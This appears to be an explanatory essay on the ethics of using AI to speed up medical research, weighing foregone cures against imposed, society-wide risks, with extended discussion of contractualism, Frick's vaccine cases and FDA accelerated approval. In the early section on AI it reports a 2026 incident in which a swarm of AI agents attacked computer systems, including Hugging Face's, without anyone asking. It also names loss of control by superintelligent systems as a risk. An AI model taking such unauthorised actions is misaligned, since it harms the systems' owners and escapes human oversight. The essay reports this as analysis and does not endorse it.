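# Faster cures and shared risks: the ethics of accelerating medical research with AI, and who should decide

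## The choice between faster cures and a risk to everyone

Artificial intelligence may produce medical treatments sooner than human researchers would alone. Some of the systems that might do so could also cause great harm, including to people who never agreed to the risk and cannot avoid it. The ethics of using AI to accelerate medical research concerns how to weigh the deaths that faster research would prevent against those that faster AI development might cause, and who has the right to choose.

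Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, addressed both sides of this choice in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years, but he also called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. He mentioned that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

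That missing treatment is a foregone cure, a treatment that people would have had in time if research had gone faster, and that they die or suffer without. The other side of the choice is an imposed risk, a chance of harm that one party creates for others who have not agreed to it. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes one from 1954, when the United States tested a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons, but it reached 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation and caused a disputed number of deaths.

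A society-wide risk is an imposed risk that nobody in a society, or in the world, can opt out of. Olle Häggström describes living under such a risk in *full speed ahead*. He is 58, and he thinks that Amodei's decisions affect his chance of living to 65.

### How AI could speed up medicine

"AI" in this debate covers at least three different things, and they carry different risks.

Narrow AI tools each do one job, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, which matter because many drugs work by fitting onto a protein. NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer's To Be Cured In 10 Years?* reports that one such tool, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, has predicted more than 200 million structures. Other tools propose molecules that might fit, so chemists start from a shorter and better list. These tools save time early on, but laboratory work, animal testing, human trials and regulatory approval still follow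 and take up much of the 10 to 12 years that a drug needs. The added risk is small. If a tool proposes a bad drug, the first people at risk are trial volunteers, and rules already exist to protect them. Someone could use a tool for designing useful molecules to design harmful ones, but would still need the skill and equipment to make them.

A general AI system could do a researcher's work. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, which could work alone on a task for days or weeks, direct experiments and control laboratory equipment. Its owner could run millions of copies, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Physical processes would still limit the pace of research, since cells take time to grow and patients take time to recover. Companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems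 at a given time, have started to apply it to medicine. According to Kalinic, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, Anthropic has begun its own drug discovery and has reportedly opened a laboratory.

That breadth creates a risk of misuse, in which people use a system to do great harm. A system that can help a scientist understand an infection can also help someone who wants to spread one, so its developer has to find a way to help the scientist and refuse the other person. In June 2026, after the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, Amodei warned that biological risks and "serious AI autonomy risks" might soon follow, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported.

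The largest hopes rest on superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that such a system could devise cures for all diseases and therapies that restore old people to youthful health. Misuse remains a danger, and there is the added danger of loss of control, in which the system acts against human intentions and nobody can stop it. Bostrom argues that high risks are often worth accepting, but he calls the risks from AI itself unprecedented.

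Loss of control may come before superintelligence, however. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei cites the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He notes that it hurt no one and did little economic damage, but he worries about a more capable swarm with the same faults.

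"AI will cure diseases" and "AI might kill everyone" can both be true, because they can refer to different systems. A limit on frontier AI need not restrict AlphaFold. Patients would lose the cures that depend on general systems or on superintelligence, but it is uncertain how many there would be, since drug-company executives doubt that the promised cures would come within a decade anyway.

### Whether to take a risk, and who may take it

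Even if a reliable estimate of the costs and benefits showed that a risk was worth taking, it would not settle who may decide to take it.

In a Minnesota case, a surgeon took a risk that may well have been medically sensible but was not his to take. His patient had agreed to an operation on her right ear. While operating, he found that ear in better condition than he had expected, decided that the left ear needed the operation instead, and went ahead. Her family doctor was in the room and agreed with the diagnosis. *Mohr v. Williams* (1905) describes the operation as "in every way successful and skilfully performed", but the patient claimed that it had badly damaged her hearing, and she sued. Lewis (1906), writing for the court on a second appeal in *Mohr v. Williams*, restated its holding that without her consent, express or implied, the surgeon had no authority to operate on the left ear,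 and that doing so was assault and battery. The extent of her injury would affect how much money she could recover.

Medicine settles most questions about whether to take a risk through informed consent, which is agreement by a person who understands the risk and is free to refuse it. This does not work for a risk to everyone. Nobody can ask eight billion people, and if each of them held a veto, one refusal would decide for everyone else, including people who are dying.

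The decision then needs another justification, which political philosophers call legitimacy, the right of a decision-maker to settle a matter for people who may disagree with the outcome. Enoch's *On Estlund's democratic authority* summarises the view of the American philosopher David Estlund that a state is legitimate when it may issue and enforce its commands because of the process that produced them, so being right about the policy is not enough.

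Estlund calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. It matters for AI because the people who understand the systems best mostly work for the companies that build them. He described the fallacy in Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), replying to the idea that economists should get more votes because they know more about economics: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He argues that reasonable citizens may doubt that the experts have superior judgement, and can't be expected to accept it as a ground for ruling them. Fabienne Peter, in *Political authority and expertise*, adds that political decisions often concern complex issues on which no sufficiently robust expertise exists.

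Expertise still matters, because a parliament with every right to decide can accept a terrible risk if it ignores the people who understand that risk. It is also possible for people to make a good decision that they had no right to make.

### What counts as a risk worth taking

People who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether a risk is worth it, because they count the results differently.

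Suppose a disease will kill 100 people this year in a town of 100,000, and nobody can say which 100. Treating the whole town would prevent those deaths but kill 10 other people, who also can't be identified in advance. The treatment is good for everyone ex ante, or judged by each person's prospects beforehand, because it cuts each resident's chance of dying from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. It is not good for everyone ex post, or judged by what actually happens, because 10 residents die who would have lived, and their families may not accept that the favorable odds justified those deaths.

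A second disagreement is about whose lives count. A person-affecting view counts only effects on people who exist now or will exist whatever anyone chooses. An impersonal view also counts the lives of possible future people, including those who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Bostrom observes that a person's own risk of death stands out on the first view, while humanity's survival becomes the central concern on the second. If only people now alive count, they might have reason to gamble on superintelligence, because disease and ageing will otherwise kill the same people a catastrophe would. If future generations count as well, some people would die because of a ten-year delay, but extinction would kill them too and prevent the lives of everyone who would have come after.

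Trials give a rough frequency of harm for an ordinary drug, but AI catastrophe is a case of deep uncertainty, meaning that experts cannot agree even roughly on its probability. One of Anthropic's safety leads put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10%, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). In Bostrom's reading, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, regard disaster as almost certain. Bostrom's own models use starting risks from 1% to 99%. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) said that nothing in his long discussion of the dangers was meant to express certainty "or even likelihood". Researchers can still calculate expected deaths, but the result depends heavily on whose estimate they start with.

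### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Suppose the expected deaths from going fast equalled the expected deaths from going slowly. Many people would still say that going fast was worse, because a developer whose system kills people has done harm, while a developer who holds back has allowed a disease to go on doing harm. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results alone, deny that this difference matters in itself.

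The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* begins with two cases that James Rachels published in 1975. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and leaves him there. Rachels thought Smith was no worse than Jones, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

Scott Hill objects that Smith and Jones did not face the same choice, since Jones could have killed the boy or let him die, while Smith had no chance merely to let him die. Hill adds a third man, who finds his cousin drowning and kills him when he could have let him drown. Hill thinks this man is worse than either Smith or Jones, and that the best explanation is that killing is worse than letting die. Frances Kamm thinks that if killing the culprit would bring the child back, it would be permissible to kill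 Smith but not Jones.

Warren Quinn's reply is the most useful one for public policy. He holds that the distinction is about how much justification an act needs, and that two acts without any justification can be equally bad. The right not to be harmed by another person is stronger than the right to be helped, so it takes more to override it. On this reading, imposing a risk requires a stronger justification but is not forbidden. Kamm illustrates this with a runaway trolley heading towards five people, which a bystander could turn onto another track where five others are standing. Kamm thinks it clear that the bystander must not turn it, whereas many people think that a bystander may turn a trolley from five people onto one.

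For AI, this means that the cures would have to outweigh the expected harm by some margin, though nobody has a principled figure for it. Causing a death can still be killing even if the outcome was uncertain, just as a poisoner whose dose had a 20% chance of failing has still killed the victim if it works.

Slowing research may count as either allowing harm or doing harm, depending on who slows it. A company that holds back its own research resembles a donor who cancels a regular payment to a starving child, which the philosopher Jonathan Bennett treated as allowing harm. A government that forbids a willing company to continue is closer to someone who holds back a rescuer on the riverbank, which looks much more like doing harm. Anyone who uses this distinction to defend a legal limit on AI owes an answer to patients who believe the limit does them harm.

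### Why some victims are harder to see

When a new technology kills someone, we know who died and when, and there is a company to sue. When someone dies for lack of a cure, the cause of death is a familiar disease such as cancer or heart disease. Bostrom puts deaths from disease, ageing and other causes at 170,000 a day, but nobody can trace any one of them to a decision to go slowly, because nobody knows which cure would have come, or when. Amodei can cite his father as an example only because the cure arrived soon after his death.

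Officials can therefore expect an inquiry if they approve a dangerous product, but usually not if they delay a good one. This is some reason to suspect that public decisions give too little weight to the cures lost through delay. But the point does not apply unchanged to AI, because the victims of a possible AI catastrophe are as hard to identify in advance as the patients whom a faster cure would save, and an extinction would leave nobody to hold an inquiry.

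### Five questions for every case

Vaccines, laboratory experiments and AI models differ in most respects, but the same five questions apply to each.

1. Who gains? The answer may be patients who are dying now, patients decades away, or the company that sells the treatment.
2. Who bears the risk? It matters whether they are the same people as those who gain, and whether they can refuse.
3. How well does anyone know the risk? A figure from a trial deserves more trust than a calculation, and the designers of the Bikini bomb had a calculation.
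4. Can anyone reverse it? A regulator can withdraw a drug. Nobody can call back an infection that has spread around the world, or undo an extinction.
5. Who decided, and by what right? The decision may have come from the people at risk, their government, a group of scientists or a company's chief executive.

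## A vaccination programme that harms a few: when people may be put at risk for others' benefit

In a 2015 paper called *Contractualism and Social Risk*, the philosopher Johann Frick imagined a virus that will kill one million children unless they get a vaccine. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes the three vaccines in Frick's cases. Frick numbers them, but names are easier to follow:

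- The disabling vaccine saves every child, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- The risky vaccine gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of getting no protection at all and dying. One child's luck has no effect on another's.
- The selective vaccine protects 999,000 children completely. It does nothing for the other 1,000, because of their genes, and doctors already know who they are.

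Frick invented the figures. In his cases the virus does all the harm, and the children who die are those the vaccine failed to protect. A vaccine that itself killed 1,000 children would be harder to defend, at least for anyone who distinguishes doing harm from allowing it.

The risky vaccine would fail to save about 1,000 children, and the number would almost certainly be between 900 and 1,100. The selective vaccine would lead to about the same number of deaths, but doctors could identify in advance which children would die.

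### Adding up the benefits

One way to choose is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results for everyone. Rüger supposes that a life in full health is worth 10, a life with one paralysed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. The expected value for each child is then 8 with the disabling vaccine and 9.99 with the risky one, which gives totals of 8 million and 9.99 million for a million children. The risky vaccine would still have the higher total if the paralysis were much milder, as long as the paralysis took away more than a thousandth of the value of a life.

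The selective vaccine also scores 9.99 million, so on this reckoning it is as good as the risky one, even though 1,000 particular children have no chance. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, identifies the general problem that expected-value reasoning treats people only as places where benefits and losses occur, so a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another. This reasoning also makes no moral distinction between taking a risk for one's own advantage and making another person take it.

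### Justifying a risk to each person

The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked instead whether the person acting could justify the act to everyone it affects. In his theory, called contractualism, an act is right only if it follows a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. People may object on their own behalf, but they can't add their objections together. A doctor who can either save Ann from a terminal illness or spare other people a mild headache should therefore save Ann, however many people have headaches.

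Any of the 1,000 unprotected children could object that the selective vaccine leaves them to die, and no child with a paralysed leg has as serious a complaint. A contractualist would therefore choose the disabling vaccine over the selective one.

Whether a contractualist chooses the risky vaccine depends on whether the children's complaints are judged ex post, by what actually happens, or ex ante, by each child's prospects beforehand. Ex post, some child will have died who would have lived with a paralysed leg if given the disabling vaccine. Her complaint is stronger than anyone's complaint about paralysis, even though nobody knows yet who she will be, so a contractualist who reasons ex post chooses the disabling vaccine. Ex ante, the risky vaccine exposes each child to at most a 0.1% chance of death. A complaint against that risk is only a thousandth as strong as a complaint against certain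 death, and weaker than a complaint against certain paralysis, so a contractualist who reasons ex ante chooses the risky vaccine.

| Way of reasoning | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Risky and selective, equally | Disabling |
| Contractualism, ex ante | Risky | Selective |
| Contractualism, ex post | Disabling | Risky and selective, probably equally |

Frick defends the ex ante reading by considering each child separately. If Ann were the only child, and the doctor cared only about her, the doctor would give her the risky vaccine. The same is true of each of the other 999,999 children. Whatever happens afterwards, the doctor can tell any of them, "When we had to choose, we did what was in your own best interest." Rüger finds this argument "very seductive" but rejects it.

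Everyday risks give contractualists another reason to judge actions ex ante. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Bob, who lives in a large city and benefits from cars every day until a faultless driver kills him while he is out walking. Bob would have been better off if nobody had driven. Judged ex post, his complaint outweighs anyone's interest in getting to work, and since a big city will always have someone like Bob, driving would have to stop. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, concludes more generally that the contractualist principles that differ from adding up harms and benefits across people would rule out all action if people applied them to everyday risks.

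On the ex ante view, driving is permissible because the benefits of cars to Bob far outweigh the small risk to him. Scanlon originally took the ex post view but later changed his position, crediting an early version of Frick's paper. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James 2012) describes a problem with this change. If only expected outcomes count, it becomes unclear how contractualism differs from cost-benefit analysis. The two still differ in Frick's case, because only the contractualist objects to abandoning 1,000 known children.

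### Rights against risk

If people have a right not to be harmed by others, it seems natural that they also have a right not to be put at risk of harm by others. According to Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, many philosophers accept this but have trouble saying exactly what the right covers. A right against every risk would forbid driving, which puts pedestrians at risk, and even making toast, since a toaster can start a fire that spreads to the flat next door.

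Rights theorists could exempt very small risks, but they would then have to say how small, and a small risk to each of a great many people still harms some of them. McCarthy, in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, reports that Robert Nozick, who built his political philosophy on individual rights, thought risk posed "serious" problems for any theory of natural rights and found it difficult to see a solution.

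Judith Jarvis Thomson distinguished between infringing a right, which is sometimes permissible, and violating it, which is not. A careful driver might infringe a pedestrian's right without doing anything wrong. This still leaves open why the infringement is permissible, and if the reason is that the benefits are large enough, the right has little effect on the conclusion. Steigleder, in *Risk and Rights*, writes that attempts to decide which risks are acceptable given people's rights are still only philosophical sketches.

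Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher of risk, has a more practical proposal. He holds that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Other drivers endanger Bob, but Bob also drives, and he eats food that lorries deliver. It would not be enough for the city as a whole to gain from cars, because Bob himself has to gain.

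The risky vaccine passes Hansson's test because it improves the prospects of every child who runs the risk. The selective vaccine fails the test for 1,000 children, unless it is part of a wider health programme that benefits them in some other way.

A rights theorist might object to either vaccine if the state made it compulsory. In *Vaccination, Risks, and Freedom*, Giubilini and Savulescu defend compulsory vaccination despite the small risk of side effects. They argue that the reasons that justify seat belt laws also justify compulsory vaccination. A seat belt, like Frick's risky vaccine, protects the person who has to accept it.

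### A thousand foreseeable deaths

Before anyone is vaccinated, the risky vaccine is in every child's interest, but about 1,000 children will die after getting it, and they would have lived if they had been given the disabling vaccine instead. Their parents can fairly say that the authorities knew this would happen.

Frick replies that knowing someone will die is different from knowing of a particular person that they will die. The selective vaccine does nothing for 1,000 particular children, so nobody could tell them that it was chosen for their benefit. The risky vaccine gives every child, including those who later die, a 99.9% chance of full health, and nobody gives up any child's chance to benefit the others.

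Rüger challenges this distinction by changing the selective vaccine case. Doctors have tested the children and found that exactly 1,000 have the genes that make the vaccine useless, but a computer failure permanently destroys the results before anyone learns their names. The same number of children will die, for the same reason. Yet as far as anyone knows, each child now has a 99.9% chance of survival, so the vaccine that was unacceptable ex ante is now as good as the risky one. Rüger does not believe a computer failure could make the vaccine acceptable.

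Frick treats every probability in his cases as a measure of what people know, and he would allow a vaccine whose victims only a very expensive test could identify. He does not argue, though he could, that the risky vaccine involves real chance, whereas in Rüger's version the children's fates are already fixed but unknown.

Rüger's stronger case involves a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of extra-heavy glass. A bystander has to choose whether the villain shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 strong ones, where the broken glass will permanently disfigure the hostages and reduce each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist would save her, because on their view 25 minor injuries can't together outweigh a death.

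Suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is in the ordinary one. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed, for an expected well-being of 9.62. If he shoots at the others, each hostage's expected well-being is 9.52. A contractualist who reasons ex ante must therefore let him kill the person in the ordinary box. The answer also depends on the number of hostages. With 20, each would do better if the villain shot at the strong boxes, but with 22, each would do better if he shot at the ordinary one. The injuries at stake are the same in both cases, and contractualists set out to avoid letting numbers decide in this way.

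A defender of Frick can answer that all 26 hostages, if asked, would want the villain to shoot at the ordinary box, and a choice does not seem to wrong someone who would have made it too. But this answer depends on nobody knowing who is in the box. If the bystander could find out by lifting a cover, and chose not to look, he could hardly tell Zeta afterwards that he had acted in her interest. The same applies to health authorities that could identify the children at risk with a cheap blood test. Frick's defence of not testing relies on the cost of tests, so it would not excuse them.

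The ex post view also has a problem, because following it would leave a million children with a paralysed leg to prevent about 1,000 deaths. On Rüger's figures, the paralysis would reduce well-being 200 times as much as the deaths would. He suggests that an ex post contractualist could reject the disabling vaccine because the total loss is too grave to ignore, but he has misgivings about rescuing a theory in this way whenever it has an unwelcome implication.

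Some philosophers combine the two readings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with two cases from Frances Kamm. Many people think a city may let ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. They also think the city must let an ambulance driver brake for a pedestrian in the road, even if the delay would kill the five patients on board. A policy that was fair to everyone in advance does not settle what the driver owes a person he can see. Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* proposes another way to combine the two readings.

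### When some people gain and others bear the risk

In Frick's case, the children who run the risk also stand to gain, but often the risk falls on some people and the benefit goes to others. During the COVID-19 pandemic, children missed months of school even though the virus posed very little danger to them, and much of the benefit went to older people. In *Trading Off Lives and Livelihoods*, Bognar argues against using contractualism to settle such choices, which governments have traditionally made using cost-benefit analysis.

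Suppose that a research programme would save 1,000 patients who would otherwise die, but would expose a million healthy people to a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The programme would then save as many lives as it would be expected to take. If we compare individuals' complaints ex ante, by the risks they face beforehand, the strongest belongs to a patient, who faces certain death without the programme. That complaint is a thousand times stronger than any healthy person's, and it would be just as strong if the programme saved only one patient and still caused 1,000 expected deaths among healthy people. A contractualist could give extra weight to the healthy people's complaints because the programme would harm them, whereas the disease kills the patient. But the extra weight would have to be more than a thousandfold to change the result.

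In Frick's own version of the problem, a miner called Jones is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. The same money could make the mine safer for 100 other miners, reducing each one's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, which would save two lives on average. Frick thinks that Jones has the strongest claim and that the rescue should go ahead. Rüger points out that the chance of at least two deaths is only about 60%, so a contractualist who reasons ex post might also rescue Jones.

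With 1,000 other miners, however, the rescue would mean 20 expected deaths, and Frick concedes that ex ante contractualism "goes too far". He says that the total loss of life must also count at some point. Francis objects that the ex ante view gives far too much priority to known victims over statistical ones, and argues that it is sometimes better to remove a small risk of serious harm from many people than to save a few from the same harm for certain.

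An abstract for a talk at the Australian National University describes critics' claim that contractualists would have to cure one patient with a fatal disease even if vaccinating many others would save more lives. The speaker agrees that this would be implausible, but argues that contractualism does not require it.

Other people bear a risk and get nothing for it. Jeb is an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path and wants nothing to do with aeroplanes. He can object to air travel before any accident happens, because it offers him only danger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the reply that Jeb benefits from living in a society where people may pursue their own goals, even when this creates small risks for others.

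Hansson could say something similar, but his proposal then depends heavily on how broadly we define the system. If it includes all of social life, almost any risk is part of a system that benefits Jeb, but if it includes only aviation, Jeb can ground every plane. A fair test would at least require that Jeb receive something he could recognise as a benefit. A cure he could use would meet that test more easily than cheap flights.

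### Paying for the harm

Compensation is the obvious thing to offer people who are harmed by a risk imposed for others' benefit. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, supposes that ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one in a million chance over a lifetime of being severely injured by falling debris, so about ten will be injured. One of them, Jeb, loses his left arm, and $500,000 would fully compensate him. Following Nozick, Endörfer defines full compensation as a payment that leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened.

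Compensation changes the answer for someone who reasons ex post. Without it, an injured farmer's complaint is enough to rule out air travel, because losing an arm is worse than missing a flight. If the farmer is fully compensated, the heaviest burden falls on the passengers who would have to stay at home under a ban, so air travel is permissible.

Ex ante contractualism does not explain why Jeb should get the money after his injury. The airlines could instead pay everyone under the flight path 50 cents in advance and give the injured nothing more. Either scheme costs $5 million and is worth 50 cents to each person beforehand, so nobody who is indifferent to risk has a reason to prefer the $500,000 payment after an injury. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to remind Jeb of his 50 cents after he has lost an arm. If people dislike risk and want the insurance, a slightly larger advance payment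 could persuade them to give it up, and Jeb would still get nothing after his injury.

Compensation does not make every risk acceptable, and no payment makes up for death. Endörfer imagines people who fire a revolver at strangers' legs, with five of its six chambers loaded, and pay for any injuries. That would be wrong even if they always paid in full. When a programme injures very many people, compensation may also cost so much that those who have to pay can reasonably object to the programme.

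When the expected harm is death, Endörfer would allow the activity if it prevents more deaths than it causes, as speeding ambulances may do. He would not allow it for convenience, and he accepts that planes should perhaps not fly over people's homes. A medical programme is easier to defend than an airline because people can also die without it.

### When everybody dies or nobody does

With Frick's risky vaccine, one child's bad luck doesn't change any other child's chances. Other risks can affect everyone at once. Suppose two programmes each affect a million people. The first creates a scattered risk, in which each person has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, so about 1,000 will die. The second creates a common risk, in which there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all million people die, and otherwise nobody does. In both cases, the expected number of deaths is 1,000 and each person's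 chance of dying is the same.

Someone who minimises expected deaths has no reason to prefer either risk, and a contractualist who reasons ex ante has none either, since each person's prospects are the same under both. Reasoning ex post can even favour the common risk. Endörfer gives future victims a veto only when it is nearly certain that there will be a victim. The scattered risk meets that condition, but the common risk leaves a 99.9% chance that nobody is harmed, so its possible victims have no automatic veto. On this view, a risk of killing everyone is therefore easier to justify than the near certainty of killing 1,000.

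That result has some merit. Under the scattered risk, the programme kills 1,000 people, and the 999,000 survivors may enjoy its benefits. Everyone shares the same fate under the common risk, so a person who cares most about not sacrificing some people for others could reasonably prefer the common risk.

The case against the common risk rests mostly on what a count of deaths leaves out. A community that loses 1,000 people still has doctors, farmers and people to bring up the orphans, whereas one that loses everyone has no future. Suppose nine million more people would have lived there over the following centuries. On an impersonal view, which counts them too, the common risk has an expected loss of 10,000 lives, while the survivors of the scattered risk can still have descendants. On a person-affecting view, those nine million add nothing to the loss, because they will never exist if the catastrophe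 happens.

One can also hold that large disasters are worse than their death tolls imply, an attitude known as catastrophe aversion. If the badness of a disaster rose with the square of the number of deaths, the common risk would be about 1,000 times worse than the scattered one. That formula is only an illustration, and someone who thinks each death matters equally would reject it.

A third reason is that the scattered risk gives warning. This reason doesn't depend on any theory about future people or the badness of disasters. If a programme starts with 10,000 people, the authorities can expect about ten deaths, and they can stop if many more people die. The common risk may give no sign of danger until it kills everyone. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Hansson observes that experts have made mistakes before, and that for other people the chance that the experts are wrong may be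 the largest part of the risk. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the experts are wrong about the common risk, and that if they are, the true risk is 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is then about 1.1%, eleven times the official figure.

Contractualists have a further difficulty if the shared risk is extinction, because their method requires someone who could object, and after an extinction there would be no future people to do so. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, gives a reason to put people who certainly exist first. He compares shooting at a person with a revolver that has one of its six chambers loaded to destroying a closed box that has a one in six chance of containing someone. The expected loss is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box because it may be empty, in which case there was never anyone to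 whom he owed a justification. Applied to extinction, this reasoning would seem to favour living patients over generations who may never be born.

Compensation is also impossible after a common catastrophe, because everyone who could pay or receive it is dead. If the scattered risk kills 1,000 people, the survivors can at least support the families, although money can't make up for the deaths. Any payment for the common risk has to come beforehand, like the 50 cents for the people under the flight path, and it has to be worth having even if the catastrophe never happens.

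## AIDS drugs and COVID-19 infection trials: risks taken by people who agreed to them

A risk is easiest to justify when the only person it threatens has agreed to it. American AIDS patients used this argument in the 1980s to demand unproven drugs, and the US government gave them much of what they wanted. In 2020, healthy people offered to let researchers infect them with COVID-19 so that vaccines might arrive sooner. Britain took up their offer, but only after regulators had authorised the first vaccines.

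### Patients who could not wait

On 11 October 1988, AIDS activists led by a group called ACT UP tried to shut down the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in Rockville, Maryland. The FDA decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States, and the activists thought it took far too long to approve them. About 1,500 people came, according to the ACT UP Oral History Project's *Seize Control of the FDA*. WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters to Demand Action* (2025) reports that police arrested nearly 175 of them, mostly for loitering.

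The protesters chanted "Fifty-two will die today", blaming the FDA for deaths caused by a virus. One of them, Dan Snow, was taking AZT, the only FDA-approved drug against it. *Police Arrest AIDS Protesters Blocking Access to FDA Offices*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that he said he had bought three kinds of experimental AIDS drugs at the protest. Patients like him were already taking unproven drugs outside any trial that could show whether the drugs worked.

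The activists also wanted a say in the research. They had studied the FDA's procedures, published a handbook on them and held teach-ins. The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control* reported another of their chants, "We're the experts, let us in!" Estlund's question about experts, "what makes you boss?", is easy to answer when a patient wants to take a drug, because she is deciding only for herself. It is harder when patients help design a trial, because the results will affect people who never chose them as representatives.

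The government gave way on both points. In 1989 Anthony Fauci, who ran its main AIDS research institute, backed a scheme called the parallel track, which became formal policy in 1992. It let people with AIDS who could not join a trial, and who had no approved treatment that worked for them, get an experimental drug while its trial continued. Activists also gained seats on committees of the AIDS Clinical Trials Group, a federally funded research network, where they could argue about who should be eligible for trials and what the trials should measure.

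Early access can weaken the trials that later patients depend on. A patient who can get a drug from her doctor has less reason to join a trial that may give her a placebo. If too few people join, nobody learns whether the drug works, and the next patients also have to decide whether to take it without knowing. The parallel track limited this problem by favouring people who could not have joined the trial.

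### Approval before proof

In 1992, in response to pressure from patients, the FDA went further and created accelerated approval. This lets a company sell a drug for a serious disease based on a surrogate measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that the FDA considers reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better, and the FDA can withdraw approval if they do not. Drugs have reached patients about three years sooner this way. Human trials take years even when a drug is discovered quickly, so rules like these also affect how soon patients could benefit from discoveries made with AI.

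Most later research on accelerated approval concerns cancer drugs, which account for most of the approvals. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) followed all 166 uses of cancer drugs approved this way from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, companies or the FDA had withdrawn 30, and 34 were still undecided.

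Conversion did not always mean that patients lived longer. Only 34 of the 102 confirmatory trials showed a survival benefit. Of the 35 that reported on quality of life, 14 showed an improvement. The other drugs may still have done some good. European cancer specialists use a scale that also takes account of side effects, and 46 of the 98 trials that could be rated on it showed a high benefit and 23 a low one.

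Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated what patients gained by not waiting. They studied about 179,000 people on Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, who took cancer drugs under accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. These patients gained an estimated 76,164 years of life, or an average of about five months each, but three approvals, two for lung cancer and one for melanoma, produced 68% of the gain. Only 45% of the patients took a drug for a use with a demonstrated survival benefit, and 17% took one for a use that later lost its approval.

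The figures support the activists' claim that waiting leads to deaths, but most of the people who took the risk had no demonstrated gain in survival. The estimate also measures only survival, so it leaves out what patients suffered from side effects. Patients could not have known in advance whether they would live longer, and they could have known that this was uncertain only if someone told them. Naci and colleagues want the FDA to explain the uncertainty more clearly. People may reasonably assume that an approved drug works, in which case their consent is not properly informed.

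Confirmatory trials matter for the same reason. In Tibau and colleagues' study, 21 of the 102 trials had not started when the drug was approved. Those drugs took a median of 5.6 years to reach regular approval, compared with 2.8 years for drugs whose trials were already under way. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to require that trials begin before approval or soon after.

### The regulator's two errors

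A regulator can approve a drug that does not work, which exposes patients to side effects without any benefit. It can also reject or delay a drug that works, and patients then die or suffer without it. Statisticians call wrongful approval a Type I error and wrongful rejection a Type II error.

No trial can eliminate both the risk of approving a useless drug and the risk of rejecting a good one. Even if a drug is useless, the patients who take it may happen to do better than those who get a placebo. Regulators therefore usually require a result so good that a useless drug would have only a 2.5% chance of producing it. A stricter threshold would stop more useless drugs but also more good ones. A larger trial would reduce both errors, but patients outside the trial would have to wait longer for the result.

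The 2.5% threshold is the same for a fatal cancer as for a mild complaint. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that the threshold should depend on how bad the disease is. Their method, Bayesian decision analysis, quantifies the harm each error would do to patients' health, weights it by the error's probability, and finds the threshold and trial size with the lowest expected total harm. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) set out the calculation in a working paper with the same title.

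If the drug is useless, everyone who takes it in the trial suffers its side effects, and so does every later patient who takes it if the FDA approves it. If the drug works, rejecting it leaves every patient with the disease. Each extra trial participant also slightly delays a good drug for everyone, and Montazerhodjat and Lo count this delay as 0.004% of the harm of rejecting the drug. A pancreatic cancer trial with 1,027 patients in each half would therefore lose about 4% of a good drug's value through delay.

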